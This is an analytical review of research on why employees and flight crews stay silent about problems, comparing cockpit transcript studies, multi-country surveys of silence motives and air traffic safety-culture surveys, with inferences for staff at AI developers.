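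Airlines rarely share recordings of normal flights and close calls, so Noort and colleagues could not compare them with crashes. Pandolfo and colleagues added near misses, mostly from a YouTube channel that collects air traffic control audio. But all 360 incidents without damage or deaths in the pool they sampled from were radio recordings, which do not capture what pilots say to each other in the cockpit. Comparing those near misses with the crashes therefore partly means comparing radio exchanges with cockpit conversation.

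Transcripts also contain no unspoken concerns, so the assistants could not tell a frightened first officer who kept quiet from one who had noticed nothing. Laboratory studies can help distinguish the two. In the experiment behind *Sounds of silence*, 404 people came to the London School of Economics for what they thought was a study of creativity. The researchers filmed them in a staged hazardous situation and then gave them a questionnaire. What people said during the situation can therefore be compared with what they reported later, although the participants were not pilots.

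The study used the airline's country as a stand-in for the pilot's, which can be very inaccurate. Peksatici (2018), in *Crew Resource Management (CRM) and Cultural Differences Among Cockpit Crew*, cites figures showing that only 700 of the 9,480 pilots registered in the United Arab Emirates in 2012 were Emirati. In Turkey, about 1,200 of 6,000 pilots were foreign in 2016. Noort and colleagues argue that such errors would make a real effect look smaller, which is true if the errors are random. They also note that employees adapt to their organisation's culture, in which case the airline's country may be the better measure.

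The study used only English transcripts, so it excluded accidents whose investigators did not publish in English. Translation may also remove some of the cues the researchers were looking for, since Korean forms of address that mark rank have no English equivalent.

Finally, the coders did not agree especially well. The researchers checked agreement on only two transcripts, totaling 291 turns, and it was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They checked whether coders agreed on when someone had raised a hazard, but not on how others responded. The power distance effect for juniors is small enough that a modest number of different coding decisions could change it.

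### Why crews at one airline kept quiet

Recordings cannot show why crew members stay silent, so researchers have asked them. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at one European airline. On average, respondents reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they had something to raise.

How often crew members spoke up varied widely by rank. According to *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that reproduces the study's tables, captains spoke up 87 per cent of the time and first officers 31 per cent. Flight attendants spoke up 58 per cent of the time, but pursers, who lead the cabin crew, only 28 per cent. Age, gender and years of service had no detectable effect. All the crew members worked for the same airline, so the airline's country cannot explain these differences.

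The survey also asked people to recall a time when they had stayed silent and to give one or more reasons.

| Reason for silence | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Difference in status | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
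| Conflict between efficiency and safety | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |

Only 11 per cent of first officers mentioned a difference in status, the concern that power distance theory predicts. They worried much more about their relationship with the captain, whom they would have to sit beside for the rest of the flight. It was mainly cabin crew who worried about punishment, so a promise of no retaliation would probably reassure more flight attendants than first officers. A third of first officers thought that speaking up would achieve nothing.

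People may misremember how often they spoke up, and may give reasons that are easier to admit, such as "I didn't want to spoil the atmosphere" rather than "I was intimidated". Bienefeld and Grote also warned that results might differ at airlines in other cultures.

Few researchers have tested this in other ways. *Investigating voice in action teams* (Krenz and Burtscher, 2020) reviews 26 quantitative studies of voice in teams such as surgical, military and flight crews. Twelve used simulators, but the only two from aviation were surveys, both by Bienefeld and Grote.

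### Teaching people to challenge the captain

Airlines address silence in the cockpit mainly through crew resource management training, which covers communication, decision-making, leadership, stress management and awareness of what the aircraft is doing.

One widely taught method gives juniors a fixed series of phrases so that they do not have to work out how blunt to be. As *Speaking Up?* describes it, the first officer says "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable", and finally tells the captain that the situation is unsafe. If the captain still does not respond, the first officer must take over the aircraft. Because the procedure requires each step, the first officer can present a challenge as following the rules, so the captain should be less likely to take it personally.

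The training also calls on captains to use the briefing before a flight to admit that they make mistakes and ask the crew to point them out. This addresses the fear of damaging a relationship more directly than a set of phrases does, because a first officer who then speaks up is doing what the captain asked.

Crew resource management began in the United States. Cookson's *Culture in the Cockpit* traces it to a 1979 NASA workshop that followed several accidents involving American airlines. These included the 1978 crash of a United Airlines flight that ran out of fuel near Portland while the crew worked on a landing gear problem. Most of the research discussed at the workshop concerned American crews. Airlines around the world later adopted the training, and in the 1980s many people in the industry believed it would work anywhere with minor changes.

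Cookson gives several reasons to doubt this. One technique for captains, admitting that they are not perfect, came from NASA research on American crews. It may work less well where a captain's standing depends more on age and connections than on performance. Assertiveness training may have the same problem. More generally, two large reviews, in 2001 and 2006, could not establish whether the training made organisations safer.

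Noort and colleagues looked for its effect by comparing accidents before and after 1981, when such programmes were starting. Listening improved after that date, but safety voice became less frequent, contrary to their prediction. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes safety voice as having improved. They found these changes only where power distance was low, and concluded that the training needs adapting for more hierarchical countries.

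However, their data do not show that the training failed there. The 1981 cutoff fits the large American airlines, but smaller operators and airlines in other countries adopted the training later. An accident at an Asian airline in 1985 might count as "after" even if nobody on board had taken a course. The first officer of Korean Air 801 still had not taken one in 1997. If hierarchical countries tended to start later, a fixed date would make the training look weaker there whether or not it worked.

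Longer recordings may also have contributed to the fall in safety voice. Older recorders kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those from the early 2000s onwards keep two hours. A longer recording contains more routine conversation, so the same number of warnings makes up a smaller share of it. The recording from Asiana 214, which had the lowest share of all, lasted 125 minutes. The published analysis does not adjust for recording length.

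Peksatici also recommends tailoring the training, for example by spending more time on how to question a captain where pilots come from hierarchical countries. Neither paper tested a tailored course against a standard one. To do that, an airline would have to assign crews to the two versions and observe them afterwards in a simulator, where researchers could plant an error and see who mentions it.

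## Do employees in different countries stay silent for different reasons?

Researchers have used questionnaires, some of them in dozens of countries, to study whether employees' reasons for silence differ between countries. Employees in more hierarchical countries seem to hold back slightly more, but the reason is less clear. The broadest study points to resignation and a wish to protect other people, while a set of smaller studies, mostly of Chinese employees, points to fear of people in authority.

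### Counting "no opinion" in 24 countries

The largest dataset comes from a staff survey that a multinational company ran in 1997. Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt (2005), in *Breaking the Silence Culture*, analysed the answers of 136,018 employees in 421 units across 24 countries. The company promised anonymity, and 78 per cent of staff responded. The researchers left out expatriates from the headquarters country, so the answers come mostly from local staff.

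Because the survey did not ask about silence, the researchers counted how often each person chose "no opinion" on 21 questions that offered it as an answer. The questions covered the employee's last performance appraisal, the local managers, an event for customers, how the company compared with its competitors, and which communication channels deserved more emphasis. On average, people chose "no opinion" on about three of the 21.

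Units in countries with higher power distance had more "no opinion" answers, after adjustments for national wealth, individualism and the age, sex, job type and length of service of the staff. Power distance explained only an extra 2 per cent of the variation between units, and the improvement in the model's overall fit was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually accept.

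In the paper's country averages, power distance is only loosely related to how often staff chose "no opinion". Belgium and Turkey have almost the same power distance scores (65 and 66), but Belgian staff chose "no opinion" 21 per cent of the time, the highest share, and Turkish staff 7 per cent, the joint lowest. American staff chose it slightly more often than Indian staff (15 per cent against 14). A straight line fitted to the 24 averages rises about three percentage points for every 50 points of power distance, or roughly 0.6 of a question out of 21.

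Two features of the workplace explained far more, an extra 16 per cent of the variation. One was formal involvement, meaning how much staff took part in activities such as quality meetings and team-building programmes. The other was a participative climate, measured by asking, for example, whether staff could "communicate openly with those above them without fear of reprisal" and whether their boss welcomed suggestions.

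The effect of formal involvement depended on both the country and the climate. The table gives the slope of "no opinion" answers against involvement. A more negative slope means these answers declined faster as involvement rose.

| Country's power distance | Weak participative climate | Strong participative climate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| High | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.29 |

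In countries with low power distance, units with more formal involvement had fewer "no opinion" answers whether or not staff felt that dissent was welcome. In countries with high power distance, this was true only where staff felt that it was welcome. If the result carries over to AI developers, a new reporting scheme might achieve little in a hierarchical office whose staff doubt that managers want to hear from them.

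Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that a good climate strengthens formal schemes more in hierarchical countries than elsewhere. Their statistical test was significant, but the four slopes do not fit this conclusion well. A strong climate adds nearly the same amount to the slope in egalitarian countries (0.18) as in hierarchical ones (0.19). The schemes work less well in hierarchical countries to begin with. With a good climate, they do about as well there as in an egalitarian country with a poor one.

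All of this evidence is correlational. A scheme may encourage staff to form and share opinions, but staff who already speak freely may also be more likely to attend quality meetings.

### Is "no opinion" silence?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who ticks "no opinion" may have nothing to withhold, which would not be employee silence. They defend the measure by pointing out that people who chose "no opinion" on one topic tended to choose it on others. Women, younger staff, newer staff and those in lower-ranking jobs also chose it more often, and earlier research had found that these groups are more likely to stay silent.

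That pattern is weak evidence, because a lack of knowledge could explain much of it. A new clerk may really not know how the company's technology compares with its competitors'. The correlations are also small, and the strongest, with job level, is −0.16.

The measure can also undercount silence. A worker who thinks the local managers are bad but is afraid to say so can rate their leadership "very good", and the study counts that as an opinion. Employees who did not return the questionnaire, perhaps the most silent, do not appear in the data. None of the 21 questions is about hazards or misconduct, so at best the study measures a general reluctance to express views to the company, which may or may not predict whether an engineer reports an unfinished safety test.

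### Four reasons to say nothing

A more direct approach is to ask people why they stayed silent. Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International differences in employee silence motives*, did this with 8,222 employees in 33 countries and 21 languages. They asked participants to think of times when colleagues or supervisors had acted in a wrong, inefficient, immoral or otherwise problematic way. Participants then rated how often they had stayed silent for each of twelve reasons, from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently). The reasons fall into four groups, three in each:

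- Resignation: the employee thinks that speaking up will change nothing. Researchers call this acquiescent silence.
- Fear: the employee expects harm, such as damage to a career or a reputation as a troublemaker. This is quiescent silence.
- Protecting others: the employee does not want to embarrass or hurt a colleague, a boss or the organisation. This is prosocial silence.
- Self-interest: the employee wants to keep an advantage or avoid extra work. This is opportunistic silence.

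An engineer in Bengaluru might keep quiet about an unfinished test for several reasons. She might assume that the company will release the model whatever she says, or worry about her next performance review. She might not want to embarrass a friend who wrote the draft safety document, or she might suspect that whoever raises the problem will have to spend the night rerunning the test. Her employer would need to respond differently to each of these, and a ban on retaliation addresses only her worry about the review.

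Overall, employees most often stayed silent to protect others (an average of 3.60) or out of resignation (3.53), followed by fear (3.21) and self-interest (2.58). The motives overlap considerably. For example, people who often stayed silent out of fear also tended to do so out of resignation (a correlation of 0.63).

The table gives the average scores for a few of the 35 samples. Canada and Switzerland each had two samples, one per language, and there was no American sample.

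| Sample | Resignation | Fear | Protecting others | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.57 | 2.35 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Denmark | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.11 | 2.18 |
| Germany | 3.52 | 2.96 | 3.61 | 2.19 |
| India | 3.70 | 3.35 | 3.85 | 3.03 |
| Britain | 3.91 | 3.48 | 3.64 | 2.45 |
| Canada (English-speaking) | 4.04 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 3.43 |
| Croatia | 4.60 | 3.69 | 4.56 | 2.59 |

The Chinese sample had the lowest scores of all 35 samples for silence motivated by resignation, fear and self-interest. English-speaking Canadians had the highest scores for fear and self-interest. The Indian sample reported slightly less silence from resignation and fear than the British one. The scores also did not follow the GLOBE project's groups of similar countries, such as "Anglo" or "Confucian Asia".

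The stereotype of the silent Chinese employee may be wrong, but there are other possible explanations. The Chinese sample was 264 people in Shenzhen with an average age of 33. Only 11 per cent were managers, compared with 43 per cent of the English-speaking Canadians. The researchers could not recruit representative samples, and they collected the data differently in different countries. The translated questionnaires also failed the strictest test of equivalence, which requires people with the same tendency to give the same answers in every language. Knoll and colleagues ranked the countries using a method that tolerates some mismatch, but small gaps between the raw averages above mean little.

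The researchers also suggest that people in different cultures may differ in what they count as silence. A Canadian who believes employees ought to speak up may remember each time she failed to, while someone who thinks juniors shouldn't comment may not see the same moment as silence. If so, the questionnaire would undercount silence in the cultures where deference is most normal, and they have no independent record of behaviour to check the answers against.

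### What went with power distance

Knoll and colleagues then tested whether power distance predicted each motive, using GLOBE's practices scores. These scores were available for only 22 of the samples, which included 5,036 people in total.

| Motive | Coefficient for power distance | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | 0.38 | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Protecting others | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.72 |
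| Fear | 0.13 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Self-interest | 0.12 | −0.24 to 0.47 |

Power distance was significantly related to silence from resignation and to silence that protects others, but not to fearful or self-interested silence. Knoll and colleagues had predicted that it would be unrelated to fearful silence, reasoning that employees who accept a hierarchy need not be afraid of it, and may even find it reassuring if they trust the people in charge.

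BI Norwegian Business School, where one of the researchers works, summarised the finding under the heading "Power distance causes more silence – but not due to fear", which is too strong. The study was a survey, so it cannot show that power distance caused anything. The confidence interval for fear also includes 0.38 and 0.40, the estimates for the two motives that did reach significance, so the data do not rule out that power distance is just as strongly associated with silence from fear. When the researchers added two other cultural dimensions to the model, the coefficient for fear rose to 0.43, close to the 0.47 for protecting others, and only the coefficient for resignation remained significant.

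The school also gives China as an example of a country where people tend not to challenge their superiors, but the Chinese participants in this study reported the least silence out of resignation and the least out of fear.

Some of these findings may be due to chance. The researchers ran 36 tests, one for each pairing of nine cultural dimensions with four motives. Four results were significant at the 5 per cent level, and about two would be expected by chance if culture had no effect. One of the four was a negative link (−0.48) between resignation and what GLOBE calls institutional collectivism, the degree to which a society's institutions reward collective effort. Staff in such countries may see criticism as help for the team. Assertiveness, which one might expect to reduce silence, had no significant relationship with any of the motives.

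The choice of power distance index also matters. Hofstede's index includes a question about fear, so a link between his score and fearful silence would be partly due to that question. GLOBE's index has no direct question about fear. If a study found a link with one index but not the other, the difference might be due more to how the indexes are built than to why employees stay silent.

### The case for fear

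Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion in four studies with 1,063 people. They measured power distance as a personal belief, asking each participant how much they agreed with statements such as "Managers should not delegate important tasks to employees".

In the first study, among 246 Chinese participants, those with a stronger belief in hierarchy reported worse communication with their superiors (a correlation of −0.32). The correlations for communication with colleagues and subordinates were much weaker and not significant. This fits the idea that the belief particularly affects how people speak to their superiors.

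The second study measured 211 Chinese participants' belief in hierarchy, then their fear of authority, then their communication with superiors, at six-week intervals. People who believed more strongly in hierarchy were considerably more afraid of authority (0.56), and people who were more afraid communicated worse (−0.34). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through a third factor, supported fear as the link between belief in hierarchy and worse communication. However, the researchers measured each of these only once, so they could not see whether a person's communication got worse after their fear grew.

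The third study was an experiment in which 185 Chinese participants rearranged jumbled words into sentences. Half got sentences that praised hierarchy, such as "Obedience from subordinates to superiors is necessary for our social order", and the other half got sentences about equality. Everyone then imagined being an engineer whose supervisor wants to save money by changing a building's design, which would make it less safe but not enough to cause an accident. The hierarchy group was less willing to argue for the original design, scoring 5.17 on a seven-point scale against 5.71 for the equality group. They also reported more fear of authority, which statistically accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the gap.

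This is one of the few experiments in the field, and the scenario resembles a real safety concern. But participants who had just assembled ten sentences in favour of obedience could probably guess what the researchers expected. The experiment also manipulated beliefs about hierarchy, not fear, so the evidence that fear leads to silence is still correlational.

The fourth study compared 210 Chinese participants with 211 Americans. The Chinese participants reported more fear of authority (3.37 against 2.74 on a five-point scale) and much worse communication with superiors (2.12 against 3.85). Even in this study, fear accounted for only about a tenth of the gap in communication.

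The gap looks suspicious. Chinese participants in the first two studies, recruited through the same website, answered the same five questions about superiors and averaged 3.71 and 3.79, almost as high as the Americans. The paper does not explain why the Chinese average then fell to 2.12. Accidental reverse scoring would have turned a true average of 3.88 into 2.12. That may not be what happened, but the comparison between countries should carry little weight until someone checks the data.

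The questionnaire also favours the researchers' conclusion in two ways. One of its five questions about communication asks whether the participant feels anxious when talking to leaders, so fear is measured on both sides of the correlation. The other four mostly ask whether leader and employee understand each other, and none asks whether the employee has ever kept a concern quiet. Dai and colleagues also tested no explanation other than fear, and resignation might have explained as much or more if they had asked about it.

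### How both findings could be true

The two sets of results could both be correct, because one compares countries and the other mostly compares individuals. A pattern across countries can differ from the pattern across individuals, as with Robinson's figures on immigrants and literacy.

Suppose a person's score for fearful silence equals a national baseline plus half of their belief in hierarchy. In country A, the baseline is 2 and the average belief is 2, so the average score is 2 + 1 = 3. In country B, the baseline is 1.5 and the average belief is 3, so the average score is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Within each country, people who believe more strongly in hierarchy have higher scores, as Dai and colleagues would expect. The two countries still have the same average score, consistent with the lack of difference between countries that Knoll and colleagues found.

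Country B could plausibly have a lower baseline if its employees trust their superiors more, or if bosses there have a stronger duty to look after their staff. Knoll and colleagues also suggest that fear depends mainly on an employee's immediate surroundings, such as their boss and team, which vary widely within any country.

The studies also differ in what they measured. GLOBE's score reflects how much hierarchy people see, while Dai's reflects how much hierarchy a person approves of. An engineer who strongly disapproves of hierarchy but works in a rigid one would score high on GLOBE's measure and low on Dai's, and could be very afraid to speak up.

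These findings may conflict less than they appear to. Knoll and colleagues cite two earlier studies of individuals, neither of which found a substantial link between power distance and fearful silence, so the evidence that deferential people keep quiet out of fear is mixed even among individuals. The link between power distance and resigned silence is somewhat better supported. It also fits the European airline survey, in which more first officers blamed their silence on futility than on fear of punishment.

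### When nobody asks

The effect of employees' beliefs about hierarchy may depend on their relationship with their manager. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Voice and Power Distance* summarises two online surveys by Botero and Van Dyne (2009), with 109 employees in the United States and 138 in Colombia. In both countries, employees spoke up more if they had a good relationship with their manager, and less if they scored higher on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). In the United States, power distance made more difference when the relationship was good. This may be because employees with a poor relationship say little whatever they believe, while those with a good one speak up unless they think it improper.

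The Colombian survey did not find this combined effect. The Institute for Public Relations suggests this may be because Colombians communicate more implicitly. But a sample of 138 is small for detecting a combined effect, and a result that is significant in one country but not in another does not show that the countries differ. The finding that both surveys share is more solid. Personal beliefs about hierarchy and the relationship with the boss predicted voice in both countries, one with low power distance and the other with high.

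Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, studied how people react when a manager gives them no say in a decision. They use "voice" to mean the chance to influence a decision, which a manager grants or withholds, so their results don't measure speaking up itself.

In the first study, 136 American and 118 Chinese students imagined working at a company undergoing major changes. Some read that their new manager repeatedly consulted staff before deciding, and others read that the manager decided alone. The students then rated how committed they would feel to the company. The second study repeated this with 183 American and 114 Mexican students, using a longer scale.

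| Participants | Scale | Commitment with no say | Commitment with a say | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (first study) | 1 to 5 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| Americans (second study) | 1 to 7 | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexicans | 1 to 7 | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Students from all three countries felt about equally committed when the manager consulted them, but the Americans' commitment fell much further than the others' when the manager did not. In a third study, 450 students in Germany and Hong Kong recalled a real dispute with another person. The correlation between how much say they felt they'd had and how satisfied they were with the outcome was stronger in Germany (0.70) than in Hong Kong (0.50).

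Part of the difference was that Chinese students saw less exclusion than Americans did in the same description. Asked whether the manager who decided alone had tried to involve them, Chinese students gave an average of 2.90 out of 5 and Americans 1.60.

However, once Brockner and colleagues accounted for each student's own belief in hierarchy, nationality no longer made a significant difference to how students reacted to having no say. The belief still made a significant difference in the second and third studies. The evidence from the first study is weaker, because neither factor was significant when the researchers tested them together, and answers to the questions about hierarchy were not very consistent with one another within each country.

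The fourth study found that employees differed in how much having a say mattered to them, even within one company in one Chinese city. It covered 253 employees of a pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, whose supervisors rated their performance. Among employees with a weaker belief in hierarchy, feeling that they had more say correlated with commitment (0.38), satisfaction (0.35), inclination to stay (0.27) and their supervisors' ratings (0.21). Among employees with a stronger belief in hierarchy, none of these correlations was distinguishable from zero.

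Lam, Schaubroeck and Aryee, in *Relationship between organizational justice and employee work outcomes*, found that fair treatment was more strongly related to satisfaction, performance and absence among employees who scored lower on power distance, whether they came from the United States or Hong Kong.

These effects are modest. In Brockner's studies, the combination of belief and having a say explained 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in people's reactions. But they suggest a problem for employers that rely on complaints, resignations or falling morale to find out that staff feel ignored, because employees who never expected a say may show few of these signs. Nobody has tested this at an AI developer, but if it holds there, staff could seem content either because managers listen well or because staff don't expect them to.

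## How much of the difference comes from the country, and how much from the workplace?

Countries differ in how often their employees keep quiet, but people within any one country differ far more. In the 33-country survey of silence motives, Knoll and colleagues found that the country accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in answers about self-interest, 6 per cent for resignation, and 5 per cent each for fear and protecting others. Adjusting for age, sex and managerial rank barely changed these figures.

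### What 6 per cent looks like

For silence from resignation, we can convert the 6 per cent into a comparison between two people by setting the total variance in people's answers to 1 and taking square roots, since variance is the square of the standard deviation.

1. Country averages have a variance of 0.06, so their standard deviation is √0.06 ≈ 0.245.
2. People within a country have a variance of 0.94, so their standard deviation is √0.94 ≈ 0.970.
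3. Pick one country a standard deviation above the average for countries and another a standard deviation below. Their averages are 2 × 0.245 = 0.49 apart, which is about half of a within-country standard deviation (0.49 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.51).
4. Pick one employee at random from each country. Both people vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.970 × √2 ≈ 1.37.
5. The expected difference of 0.49 is 0.36 of that standard deviation. On a bell curve, the employee from the more silent country then has the higher score about 64 times in 100.

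If the two countries had the same average, the figure would be 50. On the survey's seven-point scale, the two countries would average about 3.95 and 3.11.

Countries at the extremes differ more. The Croatian sample's average for resignation was about two points above the Chinese sample's. If answers were as spread out in those samples as elsewhere, a random Croatian participant would score higher than a random Chinese participant about 80 times in 100. But this exaggerates the difference, because the two samples were picked out of 35 for their extreme results, which are partly luck.

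A modest gap between two countries' averages also means a larger gap in their shares of very silent employees. In the worked example, 14 per cent of employees in the more silent country would be in the most silent tenth of everyone surveyed, against 6 per cent in the other. In an office of 200 people in each country, that is nearly 30 people against about a dozen.

The remaining 94 per cent includes the effects of personality, the boss, the team and the company, as well as error from people misreading a question or answering carelessly. The participants came from many employers, but the analysis did not group them by employer, so the workplace's share cannot be separated from the rest. If error made up a fifth of all the variation, the country's share of what remained would be 6 ÷ 80, or 7.5 per cent.

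GLOBE's measures of power distance, assertiveness and in-group collectivism (loyalty to one's family and close groups) together explained 20 per cent of the differences between countries in silence from resignation. Those differences make up 6 per cent of all the variation, so the three measures account for about 1.2 per cent of it. These figures are rough because only 22 samples had GLOBE scores, but most of the difference between countries seems to come from something else.

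### The dispute over country scores

Small shares like these have long been central to the argument over Hofstede's work. Hofstede reported that nationality accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the IBM answers. Gerhart and Fang (2005), in *National culture and human resource management*, reanalysed those data and also found a small share, which McSweeney gives as approximately 2 to 4 per cent. McSweeney also cites a 2002 review of research on individualism in which country explained only 1.2 per cent.

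*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lay within countries. The other 20 per cent or so lay between countries, nearly five times the share Hofstede himself found.

The two figures probably differ because Taras and colleagues compared the averages of samples, while Hofstede compared individuals. Suppose that, out of 100 units of variation among individuals, 4 lie between countries, 16 between groups in the same country (such as students and managers) and 80 between people in the same group. Nationality then accounts for 4 per cent. Averaging each group of 100 people shrinks the 80 units to 0.8, so nationality accounts for 4 of the remaining 20.8 units, or 19 per cent. The smaller figure is the right one for judging how much nationality predicts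 about an individual colleague.

According to Taras and colleagues, a country can stand in for a culture only if people inside it have similar values and people elsewhere have different ones. They doubt that many countries qualify. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience, and tribal traditions there often matter more than national institutions. Values may differ even between the mailroom and the executive suite of one building. Taras and colleagues suggest it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies.

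Some of their choices favour that conclusion. They had too little data for some countries, so they combined the Arab countries, most of Africa and the former Soviet republics into regions. A difference between Kenya and Ghana would therefore count as variation within a "country". Sorting people into free and oppressed societies also still sorts them by country, because political freedom is scored nationally.

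According to Taras and colleagues, Hofstede replied that the scores describe nations, not individuals, that researchers should compare matched samples, and that nations are usually the only units available.

The arithmetic supports Hofstede on the difference between nations and individuals. Knoll's samples had about 235 people each, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives:

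Reliability = (235 × 0.06) ÷ (1 + 234 × 0.06) ≈ 0.94

Perfect reliability would be 1, so these averages are precise, and each side can be right about its own question. But reliability only means that another sample recruited in the same way would give much the same average. All the Chinese participants lived in Shenzhen, so their average may not hold for China as a whole.

Matching samples by job, as Hofstede did at IBM, makes it easier to isolate the effect of country. Taras and colleagues object that it also hides how much the job matters. Researchers who hold occupation constant accept that it affects values, but they can't measure that effect.

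An employer can compare its own teams, sites and job levels, whereas a researcher working from published statistics may be able to compare only nations.

Gerhart (2009), in *Does national culture constrain organization culture and human resource strategy?*, concluded that the evidence for such a constraint is much weaker than widely believed, so companies may have more freedom in how they manage staff abroad. The worked example shows one reason this could be true. If a company in the more silent country hired only from the more outspoken half of the workforce, its average would rise by 0.8 of a within-country standard deviation. The gap between the two countries is only 0.5, so its staff would, on average, be more outspoken than the typical employee in the other country. Few companies deliberately hire for outspokenness, though, and some may hire for the opposite.

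### Which employers make people feel safe

In the 24-country survey by Huang and colleagues, all within one multinational, features of the workplace explained far more of the variation between units than power distance did. A newer study compares different kinds of organisation. Dheer, Terpstra-Tong and colleagues, in *Impact of organizational culture on employee psychological safety perception* (2026), surveyed 2,451 employees in 18 societies. They used a framework that sorts organisational cultures into four types:

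- Clan: collaboration, participation and concern for people.
- Hierarchy: formal rules, tight control and centralised authority.
- Adhocracy: innovation and creativity.
- Market: competition and results.

Employees in organisations that emphasised a clan culture reported significantly more psychological safety than those in organisations that emphasised hierarchy. Innovative and competitive cultures had no significant direct effect on it, according to Starling Insights' *Culture, Trust, and Psychological Safety* (2026). If that holds at frontier AI developers, a company's reputation for new ideas would not show that its staff feel safe admitting that a test went wrong.

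Organisational culture had its effect through trust in top management. Employees in a clan culture were more likely to believe that top managers would act in their interest, and those who believed this felt safer. Earning that trust probably takes more than speeches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Fostering Ethical Conduct Through Psychological Safety* notes that most companies now get their senior leaders' messages about ethics right, and that this is important but not enough.

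The country mattered too, though not in the way that power distance theory suggests. Dheer and colleagues found that how strongly trust was linked to psychological safety depended on the society's culture and the quality of its government. Starling Insights reports that trust was associated with a larger gain in psychological safety where government worked well and where the culture valued ethical achievement and responsible innovation. One possible reason is that employees can rely more on an executive's promise in a country whose courts would enforce it. An AI developer that ran the same trust-building programme in every office might therefore see smaller gains in some countries, but nobody has tested this.

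Employees who feel safe may describe their employer and its leaders more warmly, which would produce the same correlations even if the culture had no effect. Eighteen societies is also a small sample for testing which features of a society matter. The outcome is psychological safety, which earlier research linked more closely to silence than to voice, so these results do not show that employees in clan cultures report more problems.

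### Managers and frontline staff in air traffic control

Evidence from air traffic control is closer to safety work. *Safety culture and power* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2020) analysed a survey of 13,573 controllers, engineers, administrators and managers at 21 national air traffic providers. The survey asked how they saw their organisation's safety culture, which includes speaking up, admitting errors and challenging poor behaviour.

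Managers saw safety culture more positively than frontline staff did, and staff in countries with high power distance saw it less positively than staff elsewhere. The gap between managers and the controllers and administrative staff below them was also wider in countries with high power distance.

A company that judges its foreign offices by asking the people who run them is therefore likely to get too rosy a picture everywhere, and the picture would be least accurate in the most hierarchical countries. Applying this to AI developers is an inference, since they have no equivalent survey, but asking junior staff separately would be an easy precaution.

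Tear and colleagues found no evidence that national context affected engineers' views. That is interesting for companies with many engineers, but the result may have little to do with engineering as a profession. Air traffic engineers may work further from the managers whose authority is at issue, or the study may have included too few of them to detect an effect.

The larger problem is that the study covered only one provider in each country. If Portuguese staff, for example, rated their safety culture lower than Norwegian staff did, the cause could equally be the country or the provider. The finding about managers and frontline staff is more reliable because it compares people who share an employer and a country. But that gap is wider at some providers, and their own management could be the reason.

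It is also hard to say which part of national culture is responsible. Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, studied 13,616 air traffic staff in 21 European countries and linked lower safety culture scores to higher uncertainty avoidance. Many European countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance also score high on power distance, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically with only 21 national averages.

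Noort and colleagues drew a different lesson. If staff in some countries always give lower scores, international rankings will always make their employers look worse, and nobody will look to those employers for good ideas. They proposed adjusting each organisation's score for its country's uncertainty avoidance. This makes sense for finding the best provider among similar ones. But using the adjusted score to measure safety would be dangerous, because if a national habit really does discourage people from reporting incidents, the adjustment hides a real danger.

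### What else comes with a country

Even the 5 to 8 per cent of the difference that comes from the country is not necessarily due to culture, because countries also differ in their laws, job markets and wealth, and in how people fill in questionnaires.

Labour law is the most obvious alternative to culture as an explanation for differences between countries. Two engineers may feel the same respect for their managers, but if only one can be dismissed without a reason, that engineer has more to lose by reporting a problem. Whistleblowing laws, which also differ between the places where AI developers have offices, affect this risk too. Some countries also give employees a formal say, as Germany does through elected works councils. Knoll and colleagues suggest that such traditions may cancel out or replace the effect of a cultural dimension, and that growing up under an authoritarian government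 may separately affect how people speak at work.

Job security depends on an employee's savings and job prospects as well as the law. An employee with savings and three other job offers can risk annoying a manager, but one whose family depends on a single salary may not be able to. Savings and job offers both vary with a country's wealth.

Wealth is hard to adjust for because it may also shape culture. Taras and colleagues summarise research suggesting that richer and more secure people depend less on their group, and so accept inequality of power less readily. If wealth makes people less deferential and therefore more likely to speak up, a study that adjusts for wealth removes part of the real effect of culture. But if people speak up because they can afford to, the estimated effect of culture will include the effect of wealth unless the study adjusts for it. Huang and colleagues adjusted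 for national wealth. Knoll and colleagues adjusted only for age, sex and managerial rank, so their estimates for power distance may include some of the effect of wealth and law.

The people who answer also differ between samples. In Knoll's data, sample membership explained 16 per cent of the variation in whether participants were managers and 14 per cent of the variation in age, more than it explained for any silence motive. These two differences are easy to adjust for, but the samples may also have differed in industry, employer size or recruitment method, and the analysis did not adjust for those.

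Finally, people use survey scales differently. In the English version of Knoll's seven-point scale, 4 is "from time to time" and 5 is "occasionally", and it is not obvious which is more frequent. The standard deviation between countries for resignation is only about 0.42 points on this scale. If people in an average country tended to choose a number half a point higher than people elsewhere for the same amount of silence, that habit alone would make their country look like one of the more silent ones.

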